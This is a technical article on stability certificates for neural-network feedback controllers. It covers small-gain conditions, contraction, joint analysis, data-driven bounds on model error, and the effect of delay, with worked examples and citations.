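For positive m, the real loop is stable exactly when m is below 4. The mismatch has a gain of 0.1 and the real plant a gain of 2.5, so the theorem allows m up to 2.86. This limit is stricter than necessary because the theorem's "+1" term covers model errors that depend on the command, and this error depends only on the state. Without that term, the derivation gives the exact limit, 1/(0.1 × 2.5) = 4. But a designer who used the model's gain of 2 in this sharper formula would get a limit of 5. That would permit m = 4.5, at which the state grows by about 3.5 percent per step.

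If the model has gain g and the mismatch Δ depends only on the state, the small-gain argument gives the bound γ(F) ≤ g / (1 − g γ(Δ)) on the real gain, provided g γ(Δ) is below one. In the example, the bound is 2 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5, which equals the real gain.

The definition of mismatch matters just as much. Galimberti and colleagues define Δ as the difference between the complete responses of plant and model to a command, and their condition is γ(M) < 1/γ(Δ). The plant's gain does not appear in it because the complete response already includes the accumulated effect of each one-step error. In the same example, a constant command of 1 moves the real state to 2.5 and the model's to 2, so γ(Δ) is 0.5 and the limit on the network is 2, which is again exact for positive m. Putting the one-step figure of 0.1 into this formula would give a limit of 10, five times too high.

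Galimberti and colleagues admit that γ(Δ) would probably be unknown in practice, and suggest lowering the network's gain until the loop is stable. This is sensible tuning advice but weak evidence, because a trial that looks stable doesn't show how far the loop is from instability. They also identify one harmless mismatch. If a stable linear model is wrong only about its starting state, the error dies out by itself and any stable network is acceptable.

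The same reasoning extends to following a target. *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks* (Kirsch, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) starts from a base controller that already tracks its targets and adds a network whose contribution fades over time, so the base controller still determines the final accuracy. The paper's mismatch condition has the same form, but its gains apply to differences between runs, because a target signal need not die out. The condition covers only targets that the base system could follow perfectly without disturbances.

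### Contracting parts, but not a contracting loop

All of these conditions concern finite gain. A designer may also want contraction, which makes one run a good guide to the others. Barbara and colleagues show that the innovations form preserves contraction for linear plants, and for nonlinear plants whose whole state is measured, if the controller predicts each state from the previous measurement. They also give a small example in which every component is contracting and the disturbed loop is not. With the target set to zero, it is

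plant: x(t+1) = 0.5 |x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

observer: x̂(t+1) = 0.5 |x̂(t)| + u(t)

network: u(t) = min(2.5 − 5 (x(t) − x̂(t)), 0).

The plant and the observer contract at rate 0.5. The network has no memory and a Lipschitz bound of 5, and the model is exact. Without a disturbance, all runs converge. Under a constant disturbance of 2, a run that starts at x = 0 and x̂ = −1 settles near −1.44, but one that starts at x = −1 and x̂ = 0 cycles forever through roughly 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

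The explanation is in the prediction error e = x − x̂, which follows

e(t+1) = 0.5 |x̂(t) + e(t)| − 0.5 |x̂(t)| + w(t).

If the plant were linear, the x̂ terms would cancel and the error would depend only on the disturbance. The absolute values prevent this cancellation, so the error also depends on x̂, which depends on the command. This closes the loop around the network again, even though the model is exact.

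The damage is limited, because the size of e at the next step is at most half its present size plus the size of w. For a disturbance of 2 the error therefore ends up no larger than 4, whatever the network does, and the command and the state stay bounded as well. Barbara and colleagues call the property that survives d-tube contraction. The gap between any two runs with the same inputs satisfies

|gap at time t| ≤ κ αᵗ + c · (largest disturbance so far),

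where α is below one, κ depends on the starting states and c is a constant. Without disturbances the runs converge. With disturbances, each run stays in a tube around the undisturbed one, and the width of the tube is proportional to the disturbance. The response to known inputs, such as a target or a measured wind, remains smooth.

This is stronger than finite gain, but a test result can depend on the starting state. An engineer who happened to test the settling run would record a steady offset of −1.44 and might never see the swings of almost 16 units that another starting state produces under the same disturbance. Any safety limit should allow for the whole tube.

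A small-gain condition on the network is enough to restore full contraction. In this example, the Lipschitz constant from command to innovation is at most 4, so a network with a Lipschitz bound below 0.25 meets the condition. The network above has a bound of 5. Since the example's sensor measures x directly, the controller could instead predict each state from the last measurement. The innovation would then always be 2, the command would always be −7.5, and every run would settle at about −3.67. This wouldn't work for plants with only partial measurements. Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and treating the estimated part as a known input, which leaves less for the tube to cover.

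### Analyse the plant and the network together

The small-gain condition ignores the direction of a network's reaction. A joint analysis keeps it, by using inequalities that the activation functions satisfy. Consider

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) − φ(x(t)),

where φ is an activation function whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. The plant has a gain of 2 and φ can have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the small-gain condition fails. Now compare two runs, writing Δx and Δφ for the differences in state and in activation. The limits on the slope mean that Δφ (Δx − Δφ) is never negative. Expanding the square of the next gap gives

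(0.5 Δx − Δφ)² = 0.25 Δx² − Δφ (Δx − Δφ) ≤ 0.25 Δx².

The gap at least halves at every step, so the loop is contracting at rate 0.5 for every such φ.

The method is the same for a larger network, with one such inequality per neuron. A computer searches for a multiplier for each inequality and a matrix P such that the distance between states, as measured by P, shrinks at every step. Requiring this for all possible differences gives a matrix inequality. When the network's weights are fixed, the search is convex, so a solver can handle it reliably. Additional quadratic inequalities can represent actuator errors, delays and saturation.

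A certificate of this kind usually applies to only one trained network. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) train a memoryless neural controller for a known linear plant and accept it only if it then passes a separate check. If it fails, they retrain. Searching for the controller and the certificate together is a non-convex problem, so there is no equally reliable way to do both at once. A built-in limit on the network's gain avoids this cycle of training and checking.

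Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, measured how much precision the small-gain condition gives away. One of their examples is a 12-kilogram spacecraft that approaches another one. A linear base controller sets the thrust, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction, and the real thrust in each of two directions may differ from the command by up to 5 percent. They computed upper bounds on the gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's state:

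| Analysis | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| Full joint analysis | 1.15 |
| Reduced joint analysis (best variant) | 1.23 |
| Small-gain condition (best variant) | 1.79 |

All three certify the same loop, so the spacecraft is equally safe whichever one is used. A designer who uses the small-gain bound must plan for about 56 percent more deviation than one who uses the full analysis.

The full analysis becomes impractical for deep networks. In a separate test with 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of memory on a laptop at 80 layers. Wang and colleagues' reduced version summarizes the early layers and keeps the detailed connection between plant and network. It still worked at 5,000 layers, with a bound of 6.92, compared with 7.61 for the best small-gain result. Failing to find a certificate with the reduced search is not evidence of instability.

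Wang and colleagues also caution that runs can converge to each other without coming to rest. For example, all runs of x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + sin t converge to each other, but they all keep moving. If one run settles, the others must settle at the same point, so for a docking manoeuvre somebody has to establish separately that one run settles.

### Policies that fail after the test ends

Barbara and colleagues tested the innovations form in simulation, using RENs as the Youla parameter, a combination they call a Youla-REN. In a preliminary example, the training objective penalized only large commands, so a policy could minimize it by doing nothing, which would have left the plant unstable. The learned policy reduced the penalty considerably and still kept the loop stable.

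A harder test used a classic problem in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the standard theory of optimal control for linear plants with random noise:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v.

An LQG controller combines a state estimator with optimal feedback from the estimate. For this plant, John Doyle showed in 1978 that its gain and phase margins can be arbitrarily small. A short calculation makes the problem concrete. Let the optimal controller issue u = −f (x̂₁ + x̂₂), let its estimator correct both estimates by d times the measurement error, and let the actuator deliver m times the command. The loop can be stable only if

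m < 1 + 1/(f d).

Both f and d grow without limit as the designer penalizes the state more heavily and assumes more process noise. If each is 100, an actuator just over 0.01 percent too strong destabilizes the loop, so the controller is unusable on a real machine even though it is optimal for the exact model.

Barbara and colleagues trained two kinds of policy on this plant, in runs of 100 simulated seconds. Both added a REN to the same deliberately suboptimal LQG controller. The network acted on innovations in the Youla-REN and directly on measurements in the alternative. The Youla-REN policies converged smoothly to almost the optimal cost. The alternative policies never came close to that cost and repeatedly became unstable during training.

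More worryingly, two snapshots of the alternative, from epochs 1,500 and 4,000, appeared to stabilize the plant over the training horizon and had a lower cost than the base controller. Both diverged in longer simulations after training, while the Youla-REN policies remained stable throughout. A slowly growing mode can be too small to notice in a short run. At 1 percent growth per second, a deviation of 0.001 is still below 0.003 after 100 seconds but exceeds 20 after 1,000.

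The stability guarantee applied to the simulated plant, which matched the model exactly. It doesn't rule out the controllers that Doyle warned about, and a Youla-REN that approaches the optimal cost may well have similarly small stability margins. The experiment is good evidence that building in loop stability is better than judging stability from short runs, but it isn't evidence of robustness to model error.

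### A cart-pole with an uncertain mass

In another study, Barbara and colleagues examined robustness using a simulation with linear dynamics, in which a cart balances a pole whose mass the controller does not know. The cart weighs 1 kilogram, and the pole is 10 metres long and weighs between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The design had four parts.

1. They designed an LQG base controller for a mass of 0.2 kilograms and tuned its estimator so that the loop was stable over the whole range of masses.
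2. They examined the gain from the network's command to the innovations, at each frequency and for different masses. With the right mass this gain would be zero, so all of it comes from the mass error.
3. They placed a filter in front of the network, which lets it react strongly at moderately high frequencies, where fast corrections of the pole angle help, and weakly at low ones.
4. They computed the largest gain of the filtered loop and set the REN's Lipschitz bound to its inverse, as the small-gain condition requires.

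Training then used random masses from the range. The resulting policy was stable at every mass tested, in runs eight times as long as the training horizon. Its performance was close to that of a fixed LQG controller designed with knowledge of the true mass. For comparison, Barbara and colleagues added an ordinary recurrent network (an LSTM) to the base controller, without any stability guarantee. It performed well at most masses but was unstable for light poles, and again the instability was hard to see within the training horizon. Networks that controlled the cart without a base controller did worse and often never learned to stabilize it. The researchers concede that more tuning or longer training might have produced stable policies of this kind.

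They then removed one component at a time. All the reduced versions kept their stability guarantee, so they differed only in performance. With a linear Youla parameter, performance levelled off much lower. Removing the filter also reduced performance, because a single bound then had to hold at all frequencies. Performance fell most when the network acted on measurements instead of innovations.

The Lipschitz bounds in these designs are easy to misread. The bound was 1.7 for the full design, 120 without the filter and 0.15 for the network that acts on measurements. It would be wrong to conclude that the unfiltered network is seventy times as free as the full design. The filter rescales the signal before it reaches the network, and the designs did not all use the same filter. Its formula is

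W(s) = (s + 3)⁴ / (ν (s + 50)⁴),

with ν = 0.0005 for the full design and ν = 0.01 for the network on measurements. Multiplying each bound by the gain of its filter gives the reaction that the design really permits. These figures are for the formula itself, before conversion to discrete time steps:

| Design | Lipschitz bound | Permitted gain, very low frequency | Permitted gain, very high frequency |
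|---|---|---|---|
| On innovations, with filter | 1.7 | 0.044 | 3,400 |
| On innovations, no filter | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| On measurements, with filter | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 15 |

The unfiltered network is allowed more gain at low frequencies and much less at high ones, where the extra gain was useful. The Lipschitz bounds of the two filtered designs differ by a factor of 11, but their permitted gains differ by a factor of about 227 at every frequency. Even the comparison of gains is imperfect, because innovations and measurements are different signals. A Lipschitz bound in a safety claim is therefore meaningless unless the claim also states the filters and units.

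### What a margin costs

Every allowance for model error reduces performance. In the condition of Furieri and colleagues, doubling the mismatch halves the learned part's allowed gain, and with enough mismatch the machine is left with only its base controller. They leave open how much the best achievable performance suffers, which has been answered rigorously only for linear plants with quadratic costs. A designer can, however, choose where to give up performance. The cart-pole filter does this by permitting strong reactions only at frequencies where the loop can tolerate them.

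There is a limit to such shaping, at least for linear loops. Let L be the response of the cut loop, as in the definition of the gain and phase margins, and let S = 1/(1 + L). The size of S at a given frequency is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance: below one it suppresses the disturbance, above one it amplifies it. If the cut loop has no unstable modes and its response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

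∫ ln|S| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

Suppressing oscillations in one frequency band amplifies them in another. Unstable modes make the Bode sensitivity integral positive, so an unstable plant requires more amplification for the same suppression. In *Data Center Oscillation Isolation and Grid Support*, Feng (2026) applies this rule to batteries and capacitors that smooth a large facility's power demand. In one numerical example, the storage cuts oscillations at 3 hertz to 11 percent of their original size but more than doubles those near 48 hertz.

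The loop also tolerates the least model error in the amplified band. The size of S is the inverse of the distance between L and −1, the point at which an oscillation sustains itself. An amplification of 2.2 puts L within 0.46 of that point, and a model error of that size in the wrong direction would bring the loop to the edge of instability. Training a controller only to suppress the disturbances in its simulator does not penalize amplification at frequencies the simulator never excites, so it may shift the amplification to those frequencies, where the model is often least accurate.

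## Bound the model error from data

Any stability proof that allows for model error needs a number for that error, such as γ(Δ) in the condition of Furieri and colleagues. This number has to come from knowledge of the hardware, measurements, or both, because no certificate of the network can supply it.

### Where the number can come from

The simplest way to bound the model error is to use a range for each physical parameter. If the coefficient of the scalar plant lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and the model uses 1.2, the one-step error is at most 0.1|x|, so its gain is at most 0.1. This bound holds at every state, including untested ones. But it covers only errors in the parameters, not effects that the model leaves out, such as a flexible shaft.

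For linear systems, a designer can sometimes check stability directly over a whole range of parameter values. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (Katsamaki and Rouillier, 2026) considers a sixth-degree polynomial whose roots determine whether a system is stable, and lets each coefficient vary independently. Kharitonov's theorem reduces checking this infinite family to checking four polynomials. Every polynomial in the family is stable if the coefficients vary by up to 12.5 percent, but some are unstable if they vary by up to 25 percent.

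When the ranges are unknown, engineers fit a model to recorded runs and examine the residuals, the differences between the model's predictions and the measurements. Schoellig and colleagues explain that for a linear plant, the fit also yields limits on the errors ΔA and ΔB in the model's coefficients, often as a region that contains the true values with a chosen probability. The model error is then ΔA x + ΔB u, and its gain relative to |x| + |u| is at most the larger of the two coefficient errors. *Stochastic Subspace Identification* (2012) converts such limits into a bound on the error's gain over all frequencies. These results assume that the plant is linear, and a fit to small movements around one operating point is weak evidence about large movements.

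In a frequency-response test, an engineer drives the plant with sine waves and compares its response with the model's. If plant and model are linear and stable, the gain of the mismatch is the largest difference over all frequencies. *Distributionally Robust Frequency Response Estimation Using Non-Steady-State Frequency-Domain Data* (2026) derives error bounds for such estimates at a stated confidence level, but they apply to individual frequencies, and the worst frequency may lie between two tested ones. Katsamaki and Rouillier give an example, an oscillator with very little damping:

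G(s) = 1 / (s² + 0.002 s + 1).

Its gain is about 500. Sampling it at 200 frequencies, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100, gives an estimate of 22, because the resonance is narrower than the spacing. If this were the response of a model mismatch, a designer who trusted the test would allow the network about 23 times too much gain. An evenly spaced grid needs about 9,500 frequencies to guarantee an estimate within 10 percent of the true peak, and the designer can calculate that number only if the smallest possible damping is known in advance. *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (2018) describes an alternative for linear plants, a series of experiments that home in on the input signal that the plant amplifies most.

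Researchers also train a second model to bound the first model's error as a function of state and command. The simulation-gap functions discussed below are examples.

### Small average error, large worst-case gain

Training usually minimizes the mean squared error over the data, whereas a gain is a worst case over all signals. The difference matters because a feedback loop can repeatedly return the plant to the state where the model is least accurate.

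Suppose the model of a stabilized plant is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t). The real plant matches it exactly, except that within 0.005 of x = 1 friction adds 0.5 to the next state. Over states spread evenly between −10 and 10, the root-mean-square error is only about 0.011. But with no input, a state inside the interval follows x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5, which brings it closer to 1 at every step, so the plant sticks there until something pushes it out. The error has a gain of about 0.5 and the model has a gain of 2, so their product is just above one and the small-gain condition correctly fails. A test at 1,000 random states would miss the interval about 61 percent of the time.

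### Data can refute a bound but not confirm it

Even a million measured one-step errors below 0.05 do not prove that a model's error never exceeds 0.05, because the model could be off by 5 at some untested state and the data would be the same. A single measured error of 0.08 would refute the bound, provided sensor noise cannot explain it.

Control engineers call this way of trying to refute a model "model invalidation". *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) calls a model "unfalsified" if some choice of its parameters, together with disturbances inside its stated limits, reproduces the data exactly. The paper computes both the smallest limits that could explain a data set and the largest that the data suggest. As more data arrive, the smallest limits can grow but never shrink. A designer who uses the largest residual so far as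 the error bound is therefore using the most favourable value that the data permit.

Refutation can still tighten a bound if the designer starts from a wide enough range. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies this to models of blood pressure under anaesthesia. Patients respond differently to the drug, and measurements can rule out responses that the controller would otherwise have to allow for.

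The same asymmetry applies to a system's gain. Sharf (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain*, points out that an experiment with input u and output y proves that the gain is at least ‖y‖/‖u‖. An upper bound requires an assumption about how the system responds to untested inputs, usually a Lipschitz bound.

### The covering argument

Let e(x) be the size of the model's one-step error at state x. Assume that e has Lipschitz bound L and that every state in the region of interest lies within a distance r of some tested state. For any state x with nearest tested state s,

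e(x) ≤ e(s) + L ‖x − s‖ ≤ (largest observed error) + L r.

With a largest observed error of 0.05, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25. Four fifths of that comes from the gaps between samples. Halving r would reduce the bound to 0.15, but no amount of data would bring it below 0.05. If sensor noise could hide a further error of 0.02, the designer must add that too.

This bound holds only if the Lipschitz constant L is not underestimated. If the true value is 10, the same data support an error bound no tighter than 1.05. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that samples cannot give an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant unless they include every point. They can give a lower confidence bound, but safety requires an upper one. Even a good estimate takes many samples. In the worst-case analysis of *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via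 Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the number of random samples grows roughly as (1/δ)^(2d−1), where d is the number of dimensions and δ sets the accuracy.

It is better to derive L from physics where possible, and a built-in guarantee helps. The error's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the plant's and the model's. If the model is a network with a built-in bound of 1, and physical limits show that the plant's constant is also at most 1, the designer can use L = 2 without estimating it. With an ordinary network, the designer would still have to find a bound on the model's constant.

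The number of samples is the other obstacle. Let each state variable range from −1 to 1. The table gives the size of a regular grid that leaves no state farther than 0.1 from a sample:

| State variables | Samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 225 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 244 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At 1,000 samples per second, sampling takes almost three days for six variables and about 100 million years for twelve. Arranging the samples more efficiently would not make the twelve-variable case practical, because covering the volume requires at least 3 × 10¹⁵ samples. If the error also depends on the command, each command variable adds a dimension.

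A plant with memory is harder still, because the samples must cover whole input signals. Sharf shows that estimating the gain of a general nonlinear system takes about as many experiments as approximating the entire system, even though the gain is a single number. If the plant is known to be linear and unchanging, however, one sufficiently varied run can be enough. Correct assumptions about the plant's structure therefore help far more than extra data.

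### Simulation-gap functions

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) applies the covering argument to the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Its gap function is a network that bounds this difference for each state x and command u. The method has four steps.

1. They choose sample states and commands so that every state is within ε_x of a sample state, and every command within ε_u of a sample command.
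2. They run the model and the simulator for one time step from each combination and record how far apart the results are.
3. They train the network so that its output is at least the recorded difference at every sample, while keeping its largest output small. A matrix condition holds the network's Lipschitz constant to L₁.
4. They add L₁ √(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x ε_x + L_u ε_u to allow for the gaps between samples. L_x and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of the true difference.

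The result bounds the one-step difference for every state and command in the region. The theorem assumes that L_x and L_u are known, but Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate them from data, so the bound is only as reliable as those estimates.

One test simulated a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it move sideways, in Gazebo with a time step of 0.3 seconds. Along one axis, the network's largest output at the samples was 0.11. With ε_x = 0.01, ε_u = 0.014, L₁ = 10 and the other constants close to 1, the added term is about 0.2, so the total can reach 0.31, roughly as far as the robot can move in one step. Most of the added term comes from L₁, which describes the gap function and not the robot. The plain covering argument gives a tighter bound here, about 0.135 everywhere, because replacing the network with the constant 0.11 makes L₁ zero.

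The gap function was still useful for design. A controller based on the model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one that allowed for the gap reached its target. In a similar comparison on a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, only the controller that allowed for the gap kept the angle within its limits. Both experiments used a simulator as the reference, so a claim about a real robot would also have to account for the difference between simulator and robot, which these experiments did not measure.

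Many simulators also add random noise. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tests a controller that relied on an earlier, deterministic gap function, using a small wheeled robot in Gazebo. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The paper's new method repeats each one-step experiment 1,000 times and bounds the difference between the model and the simulator's average result. A controller based on the new bounds had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

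The stated guarantee is 95.95 percent for the wheeled robot and 93.8 percent for a simulated pendulum. This is the minimum probability that the noisy samples gave the designer an accurate enough estimate of the average next state, not the chance that a run avoids a collision. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore claim safety only for the expected trajectory, which can be safe when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, their average goes down the middle.

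The position bounds are also very loose. They are about 0.11 per time step of 0.01 seconds, in which the robot can move at most 0.01. The derivation also applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays from its expected value, to only one combination of state and command at a time. Each combination has a failure chance of up to 0.84 percent. With 441 possible commands, these limits add up to more than 100 percent at a single state, so the argument does not show that the bound holds for all combinations together.

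### What the probability refers to

A parameter range or a covering bound is deterministic. It holds without exception if its assumptions are true, and nothing in the calculation indicates how likely they are to be true. Probabilistic bounds come with a failure rate, but the random event differs from one method to another:

| Bound | What is random |
|---|---|
| Confidence region for fitted coefficients | Noise in the experiment, if one could repeat it many times |
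| Gaussian process | The plant itself, as one of the functions that the designer considers plausible |
| Stochastic simulation gap | Simulator noise during data collection |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration runs and the next run, all with the same controller |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function's value at each point and how uncertain that prediction is. *Frequency-domain Gaussian Process Models for H∞ Uncertainties* (2023) uses one to model a plant's unknown frequency response. The resulting probabilities depend on the designer's initial assumptions about how smooth or periodic the function is. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car on wavy terrain, where a stretch of road has no measurements. The predictions across that stretch were reliable under suitable assumptions, but wrong assumptions made them biased and the uncertainty bands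 too narrow.

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the designer records the largest model error in each of n independent runs and sorts the results. The bound is the k-th smallest value, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and the largest error in the next run stays within it with probability at least 1 − α. For 99 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest value. At the same α, with fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n and the method gives no finite bound. The method needs fewer samples than the covering argument because it concerns typical runs, so it gives no guarantee for states that such runs rarely visit. It also doesn't measure the rate of physical failures, which requires trials of the whole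 machine.

### Constant offsets

A gain is a ratio of error to signal, so it can be finite only if the error goes to zero as the signal does. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) defines mismatch as the largest value of the one-step error divided by |x| + |u|, so it must assume that the model is exact at the operating point. Real models often have some error there. For example, a robot arm with a slightly heavier tool than expected sags even when it is standing still. A constant error of 0.05 is 50 times the state at x = 0.001.

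The remedy is to treat the constant part as a disturbance. Suppose the stabilized plant is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + e(t), where the error e is at most 0.1|x| + 0.05. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.6 |x(t)| + 0.05,

so the state ends up within 0.125 of the operating point (0.05/0.4) but need not reach it. Control theorists call this practical stability, and Moldenhauer and colleagues note that a weaker result of this type is available when the model is wrong at the operating point.

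A covering bound nearly always has a constant part, because the bound does not shrink near the operating point. With the bound of 0.25 from the worked example, the same plant ends up within 0.5 of the operating point. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close the nearest physical limit is.

### Unstable plants

Comparing complete runs of an unstable plant and its model gives no usable bound on the model error, because the difference between their responses has no finite gain even when the model's coefficient is close to the plant's. For example, if the plant's coefficient is 1.25 and the model's is 1.2, the model is off by only 4 percent. But if both start from 1 with no command, their states are about 48 apart after twenty steps and about 6,050 apart after forty.

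The designer can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to use the one-step error, 0.05|x|, which has a finite gain even though the plant is unstable. The second is to compare the plant and model with the base controller running. With u = −0.7x plus an added command, their coefficients become 0.55 and 0.5, and the difference between their complete responses has a gain of about 0.22. Each number can be used only in a stability condition that defines mismatch the same way.

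If the base controller always sets the command to exactly −0.7x, the engineer can learn only the combined coefficient, 0.55, from the data. A plant x(t+1) = 2.65 x(t) + 3 u(t) would produce identical records, because 2.65 − 3 × 0.7 is also 0.55. The feedback u = −1.25x brings the state of the plant with coefficient 1.25 to zero in one step, but makes the other plant's state grow in magnitude by 10 percent per step. To tell the two plants apart, the engineer has to add a varying test signal to the command.

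### Data from a different controller

The same difficulty affects every error bound based on typical runs, because a new controller leads the plant to different states and issues different commands. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which using such a bound makes a safe plant unsafe. The real plant is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, the model is dx/dt = u, and the safe states are those with x ≥ 0. The calibration controller always issues a negative command, which increases x in the real plant, so every calibration run is safe.

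Suppose that this command is −1, that each run starts from a random state between 0 and 1 and lasts one unit of time, and that α = 0.1. The error bound is then about 6.2. A new controller is meant to keep the state from falling below zero even with an error of that size, so at x = 0 it issues a command of at least 6.2. The model predicts a rapid rise, but the real state falls at the same speed and leaves the safe set. The model error is now 12.3, twice the bound. Recalculating the bound with this controller would only increase both the command and the error.

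Their remedy is to change the controller in limited steps, an approach that *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) introduced for planning around other agents. After each step they collect new runs, and before the next one they enlarge the bound by the amount the error could grow. Calculating that amount requires limits on how sensitive the runs are to changes in the controller, so this method also relies on regularity assumptions. For learned steering, *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) adds the precaution of gathering new data only with controllers that have passed a stability check.

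*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) estimates that, around a stable base loop, an error in the network's parameters shifts the steady state by a limited amount. For a scalar loop with contraction rate α, the shift is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so it is smaller when the loop settles faster. The loop amplifies disturbances by the same factor.

A covering bound holds for any controller that keeps the states and commands in the covered region, as long as the plant has not changed since the tests. A built-in guarantee can ensure that a network does this. For example, suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + e(t), where x is the state, u the command and e the model error, and tests covering all states up to 2 and commands up to 0.5 in size support an error bound of 0.25. A memoryless network with Lipschitz bound 0.25 and zero output at zero input never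 issues a command above 0.5 in size in this region. The next state is then at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 in size, so a run that starts in the region stays there. Retraining that preserves these two properties of the network therefore requires no new tests.

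## Check delay, neglected dynamics and implementation error

The error bounds from data assume that the model error depends only on the present state and command. Delay breaks that assumption because the error then also depends on earlier commands. Slow motors, sensor filters and flexible parts break it too. These effects usually make the plant respond later than the model predicts, and that alone can destabilize a loop that was proved stable without them.

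### How much delay the scalar plant tolerates

Let the command act d steps late. With feedback of strength k, the plant with coefficient 1.2 becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − k x(t−d).

For d = 1, solutions of the form zᵗ satisfy z² − 1.2 z + k = 0, and the loop is stable if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is k, so k has to be below 1. The lower limit stays at 0.2. Longer delays narrow the range further:

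| Delay in steps | Stabilizing gains k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | none |

With a coefficient of 1.2, no gain stabilizes the plant once the delay d reaches 1/(1.2 − 1) = 5 steps. A plant with coefficient 1.5 grows faster, and a delay of two steps is enough to leave it with no stabilizing gain.

With the earlier choice k = 0.7, the system remains stable under one step of delay. With two steps, the state oscillates and grows by about 6 percent per step. The controller u = −0.7x has a Lipschitz bound of 0.7 in both cases, so its certificate can't be used to detect the instability.

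A slow motor has a similar effect. If the motor closes half the gap between its output and the command at each step, the upper limit on k is 0.8. If it closes only a fifth, no gain stabilizes the system, even though the motor's output eventually reaches any constant command.

If the delay is known to be d = 1, the controller can calculate the next state as 1.2 x(t) + u(t−1) and feed that back instead of the measurement, which restores the full range of stabilizing gains, from 0.2 to 2.2. But if the real delay is two steps, this predictor with k = 0.7 makes the state grow by about 5 percent per step. Plain feedback with k = 0.4 is slower but stable for delays of zero, one and two steps.

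The small-gain condition offers some protection against delay, because a fixed delay shifts a signal without enlarging it and so has a gain of one. For the stabilized plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), any added network that meets the earlier limit of 0.5 therefore keeps the loop stable for any fixed delay in the network's commands. The condition's strictness is partly justified, because it rejects the feedback u = −0.7x, which is stable without delay but unstable with three steps of delay. The small-gain argument covers only delay in the network's own path. If the base controller's commands pass through the same slow motor, the designer first has to show that the base loop is stable with the delay and recalculate its gain.

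If a network acts on innovations and the model is exact, there is no limit on the network's gain. If its commands reach the same stabilized plant one step later than in the model, the condition of Galimberti and colleagues limits the gain to 0.75. Adding the known delay to the model removes this limit, and only the unknown part of the delay still counts as mismatch.

### Delay margins and flight-control conventions

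A delay of τ seconds shifts a sine wave of frequency ω by ωτ radians without changing its size. A loop with phase margin φ at crossover frequency ω₂, where the amplification of the cut loop is one, therefore reaches the edge of instability at a delay of

τ = φ / ω₂, with φ in radians.

The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the loop's amplification equals one. A phase margin of 45° is 0.785 radians, which gives a delay margin of about 79 milliseconds at 10 radians per second and about 16 milliseconds at 50. If the amplification equals one at several frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of the resulting ratios.

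All the lags in the loop use up the same allowance. For a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, a plausible budget is:

| Source | Added lag |
|---|---|
| Computation, 10 ms | 5.7° |
| Holding each command for 20 ms, an average delay of 10 ms | 5.7° |
| Sensor filter with a time constant of 10 ms | 5.7° |
| Motor with a time constant of 30 ms | 16.7° |

Together they take about 34° of the 45°, which leaves room for a further 19 milliseconds of delay.

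Flexible parts can add amplification as well as lag. A resonance with a damping ratio of 0.01 amplifies motion about 50 times at its resonant frequency. If a rigid model gives the cut loop an amplification of 0.04 at that frequency, the amplification on the real machine is about 2. Stability then depends on the phase at that frequency, where the model is usually inaccurate.

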